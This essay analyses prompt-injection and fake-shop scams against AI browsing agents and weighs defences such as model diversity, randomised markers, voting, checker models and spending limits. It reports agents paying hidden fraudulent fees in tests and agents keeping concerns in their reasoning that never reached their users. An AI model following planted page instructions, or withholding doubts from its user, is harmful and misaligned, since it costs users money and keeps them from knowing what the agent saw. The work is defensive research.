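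| Scan | What it searched | What it found | Instructions seeking money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages | none of the ten most common types |
| Google | archive snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each | no total published | not among its main categories |
| Palo Alto Networks | its own security data | no total published | 6.2% of detected aims |

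*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest published count of web pages containing instructions aimed at AI systems, which works out at about eight pages per million. Site owners had written about four in five of the instructions, often to identify AI systems or keep them away from the site's content. The most common instruction told the system to return random numbers. Among the ten most common types, the closest to fraud told the AI to send its user to another website, and all 359 pages with that instruction were on one site.

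These instructions rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models, asking each to summarise a page. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. The models had no way to pay anyone, so the trials are weak evidence of how an agent with a saved card would behave. But the results suggest that a scaffold can reduce the risk by preserving a page's structure.

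Google found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to deter AI systems. It also found a few instructions meant to steal data, which it judged unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without a starting number, that could mean a handful of extra pages or thousands.

Unauthorised payments made up a larger share of the instructions Palo Alto Networks detected, at 6.2%, though still well behind instructions to produce irrelevant text, at 28.6%. The company's examples include pages that told agents to make a donation, take out a paid subscription, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. The 6.2% probably overstates how common such requests are on the web as a whole, because a security company's products are more likely than a general archive to come across malicious sites. It also doesn't measure how many agents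 read the instructions or paid.

One of the pages that Palo Alto Networks found targeted an AI system that reviews advertisements, rather than a user's agent. The page advertised military-style glasses with a false discount and invented comments, and carried 24 planted instructions meant to persuade the reviewer to approve it. If the reviewer had accepted them, everyone who saw the advertisement would have been exposed, whichever agent they used, if any. Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer.

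### A $3 licence fee

The closest thing to a live payment scam aimed at agents appeared in July 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler, describes a fake documentation page for a programming library. Hidden instructions told AI agents to buy a $3 developer licence as a routine step in fixing an error. The visible page offered human developers the same payment options. Zscaler linked the page to a GitHub account with ten projects, each leading to a similar website. One of those websites was the running shoe page that Palo Alto Networks had reported in March.

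Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a payment tool without a spending limit, and ran it on 26 models without using real money. Four models paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On this evidence, the page could take money from users of two vendors' models, but only if their agents had permission to pay without asking. Zscaler doesn't report repeated runs, so some of the other 22 models might have paid on another attempt.

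Zscaler also tested a copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, whose hidden text claimed that it was the official site. No model accepted the copy when the researchers supplied the real site for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared among other sources without the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it was the only source. The outcome depended on the information available to the model, which is further reason to doubt that one page would get the same response from every user's agent.

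Neither site has a confirmed victim. The cryptocurrency wallet on the licence page had received payments, but for larger amounts than the page asked for, so Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used it before. The low price also limits the scammer's return. In the break-even example, a scammer who took $3 from each victim instead of $100 would need the targeted model to have about 56% of agent users, instead of 1.7%, to recover $500 spent on tuning. Someone who reuses the same text on ten sites probably spends much less than $500 on each.

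The case then entered a public database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (OECD, 2026) says that the campaigns resulted in financial losses, but Zscaler's own report shows payments only in a test environment. The OECD labels its summary as AI-generated. A count of frauds based on the database alone would therefore include one that nobody has confirmed.

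Another entry, the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), reports that scammers got Google's and OpenAI's systems to display fake customer service numbers, and that users lost money after trusting them. This summary is also AI-generated. If it is accurate, the victims were people who read an answer and acted on it themselves, as with the fake handbag shops.

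### Why there may be victims without reports

No mass fraud through one agent has been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. Few people let an agent choose a seller and pay, so even a very effective page would currently defraud few people this way. They would also be hard to distinguish from the page's other victims.

Suppose a fake shop gets 300 visitors a day and 18 of them are agents. That is 6%, the share of consumers who say they would let an agent buy on its own. If 28% of the agents pay, the rate for payment sites in *ScamWorld*, the shop defrauds about five agent users a day. If 5% of the human visitors pay, it also defrauds about 14 of them. Banks would see about 19 disputed payments a day to the same merchant, all for goods that never arrived. A card statement doesn't normally show whether a person or an agent made the purchase. Some victims might not know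 that their agent had considered and dismissed a warning sign, and most would have no reason to mention it to the bank.

Agent vendors are better placed to notice these scams because they can compare sessions in which agents paid the same shop, but they publish little about them. OpenAI told Tom's Guide only that there were "a small number" of deceptive sites, and Microsoft didn't say how many agents had downloaded the malicious extensions. Web scans don't provide the missing figures, since they search for phrases addressed to AI systems, and a shop tuned to one model doesn't need such phrases.

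The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence that no such frauds have happened if they are likely to become public. If each fraud had a 20% chance of being recognised and reported, there would be an 80% chance of no reports after one fraud and an 11% chance after ten. A few small cases could easily have gone unnoticed. Dozens would be harder to miss, and so would a single page that defrauded hundreds of thousands of people through one product, because banks, the vendor and the press would all have received complaints.

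## Evidence on diversity and central repair as defences

The usual remedy for a monoculture is diversity. For browser agents, the word covers four different defences, and each stops a tuned page in its own way:

- Users can spread over different models, so that a page tuned against one model may fail on the others.
- A single product can vary its own behaviour at random, so that the agent visiting the page differs from the one the scammer practised on.
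- A second model can check the first, so that the page has to deceive both.
- Software that doesn't use a model can restrict the agent, for example with a spending limit or a payment confirmation, so that deceiving the model is no longer enough to take the money.

The alternative is to keep everyone on one model and repair it quickly.

### Spreading users over several models

Using a mix of models can increase the number of victims, because some models are much easier to attack than others. In the prompt-injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues recorded success rates of 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 1,000 users all had Opus and each agent met one attack, about 5 users would become victims. If half of them had Gemini instead, there would be about 45 victims (2.5 + 42.5), nine times as many, even if no single attack worked on everyone.

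These numbers are illustrative, because the rates come from attackers who tried many times and could see what the agent was working on. The rates also include every failed draft, but a scammer would release an attack that had already worked. In the contest's reruns, which give rough figures for that case, attacks that had broken either model worked on the same model again about half the time. Those that had broken Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had broken Gemini worked on Opus less than 10% of the time.

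| 1,000 users | Untested attack | Attack that had broken Opus 4.5 | Attack that had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on Opus 4.5 | 5 | 500 | under 100 |
| Half on each | 45 | 470 to 655 | 250 to 300 |
| All on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 440 to 810 | 500 |

Putting everyone on the more resistant model is best, or close to best, in every column. Splitting users between models helps only if they would all otherwise have used the weaker one.

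Diversity does help when the models are about equally hard to fool and have different weaknesses. Suppose two models each resist 99.5% of untested attacks, and an attack proven on one model works again half the time on that model and one time in ten on the other. Splitting 1,000 users evenly between the models, instead of putting them all on one, leaves the number defrauded by an untested attack at 5 but cuts the number defrauded by a proven attack from 500 to 300.

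How models differ also matters. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained three pools of image classifiers to recognise handwritten digits. Classifiers in the first pool differed only in their random starting values. The second pool also varied the training data and procedure, and the third varied the classifiers' design as well. Under a strict limit on how much an attack could alter an image, the third pool took substantially more distinct attacks to break than either of the others. Rival AI vendors' models may be closer to the second pool than the third, because the paper describes today's leading models as having nearly identical designs and overlapping training data.

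### A separate page for each model

If tuning a page to a model is easy, a scammer can prepare one for each popular model and show each visitor the matching page, so no single page has to work on every model.

The earlier estimates from *ScamWorld* suggest that a page tested on one model would fool about 7,300 of 10,000 visiting agents if they all ran on that model, and between 5,400 and 6,200 if they were spread evenly over six vendors. A scammer who made a separate page for each vendor's model would again fool about 7,300. Tuning the five extra pages at $500 each would cost $2,500 and bring in between 11 and 19 more victims per 100 agent visits. At $100 a victim, the scammer would recover that cost after roughly 130 to 230 visits, or after about 13 to 23 visits if tuning cost $50 a page.

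Diversity then only raises the scammer's preparation costs, which grow with the number of models worth targeting. In the original break-even example, a $500 page would not recover its cost if it targeted a model with less than 1.7% of agent users. Users of very rare models might therefore still escape the scam, unless a page made for a more popular model also works on theirs.

The scammer also has to work out which model is visiting. Agents leave clues in how they move around a page, but these identify the scaffold more readily than the model, and a vendor can change the model without changing the clues. A scammer who guesses wrong loses little, because the visitor just gets a page made for a different model.

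This tactic also makes scams harder to investigate. A vendor that opens a reported page with its own test agent may see a different version from the one that deceived its customer. Vendors comparing cases would have to share recordings of what their agents saw, since opening the same address might not reproduce the scam.

### Random variation within one product

In 1997 the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues proposed protecting people who run the same program by giving each copy small random differences, for example in how it arranges its memory, without changing what it does. Operating systems later adopted a version of this called address space layout randomisation, the kind of defence the Air Force's advisers recommended for uniform computers.

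The protection depends on the number of possible arrangements and the number of tries an attacker gets. With 65,536 equally likely arrangements, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but an attacker who can make 5,000 attempts a minute will usually succeed within the hour unless someone notices the crashes.

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, applied the same principle to AI agents. Their software puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. A fixed marker is easy to defeat once an attacker knows it, because the attacker can write a fake end marker and put new instructions after it. The software therefore picks a pair of markers at random for each request. If there are *n* pairs and an attacker knows them all, the chance that an attack succeeds is

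1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *P*

where *P* is the chance that an attack works despite a wrong guess. With 100 pairs and a *P* of 5%, the result is 5.95%. With only one pair the attacker always guesses correctly, and the formula gives 100%. Beyond 100 pairs, adding more can lower the rate by less than one percentage point, so after that the quality of the markers matters more than their number.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with 1,200 attacks of twelve known types on an agent that summarised text. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.

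Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, pointed out that if a marker from a fixed pool leaks, an attacker can reuse it against later requests. They instead generated a new pair of markers for every request. On Llama 3.3, the success rate of one disguised attack fell from 88% to 38%. On DeepSeek V4 Flash it fell from 45% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

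The improvement on Llama probably didn't come from making leaked markers useless. No markers leaked in those runs, and the attack text never changed, so the attacker never reused one. The new markers also looked different from the old ones, which may have made them easier for the model to follow. Another test shows the benefit of fresh markers more directly. An attack designed to make the model reveal its markers succeeded 47% of the time with the fixed pool and never with fresh ones. But an attack that simply asked the model to repeat its markers succeeded every time under both methods.

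Markers wouldn't stop a fake shop, because they help a model ignore commands and a fake shop doesn't need to give any. To disrupt ordinary fraud, a product would have to vary how the agent judges a seller, perhaps by changing its instructions or its view of the page. *SecInfer* (2025) does something like this against planted instructions, generating several responses to the same input. A randomly chosen set of reasoning instructions guides each response, so the method doesn't rely only on the model's own randomness. In its experiments, existing methods that use more computation on each answer gave limited protection against planted instructions.

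A scammer can respond to random variation by testing each page more times. Suppose a product switches at random between two scaffolds. A page that deceives the agent in only one of them works on half of all visits, so it has about a 3% chance of passing five tests in a row. A page that deceives the agent in both passes every time. Five tests are therefore enough for the scammer to tell which kind of page it has, and release only the second.

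The main difference from memory randomisation is that an attack on a program usually has to match one particular memory arrangement, whereas a page that looks like an ordinary shop may convince the model however the product presents it. Random variation should help most against pages that exploit a quirk of one configuration, and least against good imitations of ordinary pages.

### Why independent programs fail together

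Having several systems check one another is an older idea than AI agents. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and uses the majority's answer. The method is most useful if the programs fail independently, because two of them will then rarely be wrong at once.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar readings called for launching an interceptor. Each program ran on the same million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were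 independent, and on some inputs eight of the 27 were wrong. The students also gave strikingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Combinations of five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages produced 48 programs good enough to test. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had made the same geometry mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

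Using a different coding agent helped only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs when both came from the same agent, compared with 55% when they came from different agents.

Voting still reduced errors, but mostly by outvoting one very bad program. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average majority-vote group of three failed on 131. One program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half the total. Without it, the average program failed on about 173 inputs, and the published totals imply that voting removed only about 20% to 35% of the remaining failures.

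Ron and colleagues drew a million inputs at random and found 429 shared failures. A group of shopping agents would face a harder test, because a scammer would look for the inputs that cause such failures.

### Several models deciding on one purchase

*Mind the Web* (2025), a study of web-agent security, proposes sending each request to several models and acting only if most of them suggest similar actions. It warns that this takes extra time and money, and may work less well if the models share weaknesses.

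The results from *ScamWorld* allow a rough estimate of how much the overlap matters. Its six models had an average deception rate of 22%, with a correlation of about 0.4 between vendors. A beta distribution with those two values predicts that about 184 of the 363 sites would fool none of the models and about 14 would fool all six. The experiment found 186 and 13, so the distribution describes the overlap well. It gives these rates for groups of models:

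| Rule for making a payment | If the models failed independently | With the overlap in *ScamWorld* |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 22% | 22% |
| Two of three must agree to pay | 12% | 20% |
| Both of two must agree to pay | 5% | 12% |
| All three must agree to pay | 1% | 8% |

With this much overlap, a majority vote among three models is barely better than a single model. Requiring all three to approve a payment works better, because any one of them can then block it.

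Some safety systems already use the stricter rule. Knight and Leveson described Swedish railway signals that turned red, and an Airbus A310 control system that disconnected itself, when two programs gave different results. An agent could similarly stop and ask its user when two models disagree, though this would also interrupt some honest purchases. The two models that completed the fewest legitimate tasks in *ScamWorld* completed 94% and 96%, so the pair would complete at least 90% if they had to agree.

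These estimates describe untuned pages. A scammer who practises on the finished product tests both models at once, even without knowing there are two. If 12% of ordinary pages get past the pair, the scammer needs to try eight or nine on average before one works, compared with four or five for a single model. The extra attempts probably aren't enough to stop the scammer from tuning a page.

### A model whose only job is to check

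A checker can be useful even if it comes from the same model family as the agent. In *PromptArmor* (2025), a separate model reads an agent's input first and removes any planted instructions it finds. On AgentDojo, a common test of such attacks, this reduced the success rate to below 1%, from 55% against an undefended agent running on GPT-4.1. *PromptArmor* reports that even a model this vulnerable could find and remove the injections when used as the checker. The checker seems to have an advantage because it is only looking for an attack, while the agent is trying to get something done for its user.

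The same difference appears in *ScamWorld*. When the researchers asked agents whether the sites that had deceived them were scams, the agents recognised 95% of them. If a product asked that question before every payment and the answers were equally accurate, the deception rate would fall from 22% to about 1%. That is lower than the estimate for three models from different vendors that all have to agree. The drawback would be false alarms, which ranged from 0% to 9% of legitimate sites depending on the model.

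The checker would still share some of the shopper's mistakes. When checking, the agents missed 3% of all the scam sites but 5% of those that had fooled them while shopping. On Ghanem's proposed measure of shared failure, this gives a ratio of about 1.7, compared with about 2.5 between the six vendors' models while shopping. A checker from another model family might bring the ratio closer to 1, but *ScamWorld* didn't test one.

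A tuned page might also get past a checker much more often than these figures suggest. *ScamWorld* didn't let an attacker practise against the check and revise the page. *PromptArmor* reports that its defence also works against attacks adapted to it, but those attacks were planted instructions. Dziemian and colleagues note that adapted attacks have easily beaten some other defences whose reported attack success rate was zero.

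The scammer's advantage shrinks if the checker uses information that the scammer doesn't control. A scammer can tune a page to include better reviews and a more convincing returns policy, but can't change the date the site's address was registered or the official shop listed by the real brand. Two models from rival vendors have the same evidence if both read only the page, so giving one of them a different source may help more than replacing it with another model.

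### Spending limits and payment confirmation

Safeguards that don't use a model work the same however convincing the page is. For example, a payment system with a $50 limit refuses any larger payment. Ghanem argues that fixed checks like this avoid the blind spots that learned systems share, though only for the kinds of error they cover.

The spending limit has to be in the payment software, because a limit in the user's request is text that the model must interpret. Some agents in *ScamWorld* treated a budget as permission to pay an unexpected fee. Giving an explicit budget had no clear effect on whether agents went ahead after raising a concern.

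A spending limit reduces what the scammer earns from each victim. In the original break-even example, cutting the average loss from $100 to $20 raises the share of users a model needs for a $500 page to break even from 1.7% to 8.3%. That would protect users of less popular models, but most of the gain would disappear if tuning cost $50 a page. A low limit also doesn't stop small charges, such as the $3 licence fee that Zscaler found.

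Fake shops are almost always new to their victims, so requiring the user's approval before the first payment to any seller should catch more of them without interrupting repeat purchases. A password manager offers similar protection against copied login pages because it fills in a password only at the address where the user saved it, even if the agent believes the page belongs to the bank.

Asking users to confirm payments restores the human variety that is lost when they all rely on the same model, because a scammer can test a scam in advance on the agent but not on the people who will approve the payments. Confirmation helps less when those people see the agent's judgement first. Ghanem points out that someone who reads a machine's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check. A user whose agent presents a shop as a good match for the request has less reason to question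 it. If users approve nine out of ten payments to fake shops, confirmation prevents only a tenth of the losses.

The agent may also have noticed a problem without telling its user. *ScamWorld* recorded 220 attempts in which an agent raised a specific concern shortly before the harmful action and also wrote a response with that action. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the agent's reasoning but in none of its responses. A confirmation screen that showed these concerns would give the user much better information than one that showed only the merchant's name and the total.

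*ScamWorld* doesn't show how often users would refuse a payment, because each attempt ended as soon as the agent sent its user a message.

### Repairing one model for everyone

The case for uniformity is that a vendor with many customers sees more attacks and can protect all its customers with one change. Suppose one victim in ten reports a scam, and a vendor acts after ten reports. A single vendor serving every user would act after about 100 people had lost money. If the victims were spread evenly over six vendors that didn't share reports, each would act after about 100 of its own customers had lost money, for a total of about 600. If the vendors pooled their reports, the total would be about 100 again. Rival vendors can therefore get much of the advantage of a monoculture by sharing reports.

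Blocking speed also matters more than the number of vendors in these estimates. Spreading users over six vendors prevented about a fifth of the losses to a tested page. If visits arrive at a steady rate, halving the time a vendor takes to block a page prevents half of the losses.

The best-known repair so far concerned the copies of the Russell & Bromley and Dunelm websites that ChatGPT recommended in June 2026. According to Particle.news' *ChatGPT Returned Links to Convincing Fake Retail Sites*, OpenAI removed the reported pages from ChatGPT's index and added a form for users to report others. In the example above, a form that doubled the share of victims who report a scam would halve the number of victims before the vendor acts. Removing a page from the index doesn't take it offline, so it can still defraud people who find it some other way. The retailers and National Trading Standards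 worked separately to have the sites taken down.

OpenAI told Tom's Guide that it was also improving its safeguards to make such sites less likely to appear. It gave no figures for how long the shops had been in its results or how many the improved safeguards keep out. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* described the removals as partial and said the larger problem remained. The case shows that a vendor can remove a known page for all its users, but not how quickly.

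Removing a page is also easier than correcting the weakness it exploited. The prompt-injection contest is one organised attempt to correct such weaknesses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon helped design its scenarios, and the organisers gave each participating vendor the successful attacks on its own models and on models with public weights. The organisers plan to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models.

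The attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 transferred best to other models, but the vendors of those models don't automatically receive them. Under the organisers' rules, only the British and American government institutes receive the full set. A vendor can repair its own model for all its customers at once, but it may not know about a weakness that a rival's testers have already found.

The contest also doesn't measure how well such repairs work. Gemini 3 Pro resisted the selected attacks much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it may have improved for reasons unrelated to the contest. Replacing a whole model is a slow response to one scam.

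Changes to the scaffold, such as adding the one-sentence warning from *ScamWorld*, can reach users faster. In the break-even example, a scammer who responds by tuning a new page spends $500 and recovers it after 17 agent visits. A vendor would have to respond within those 17 visits to make tuning unprofitable, though a slower response would still limit the number of victims.
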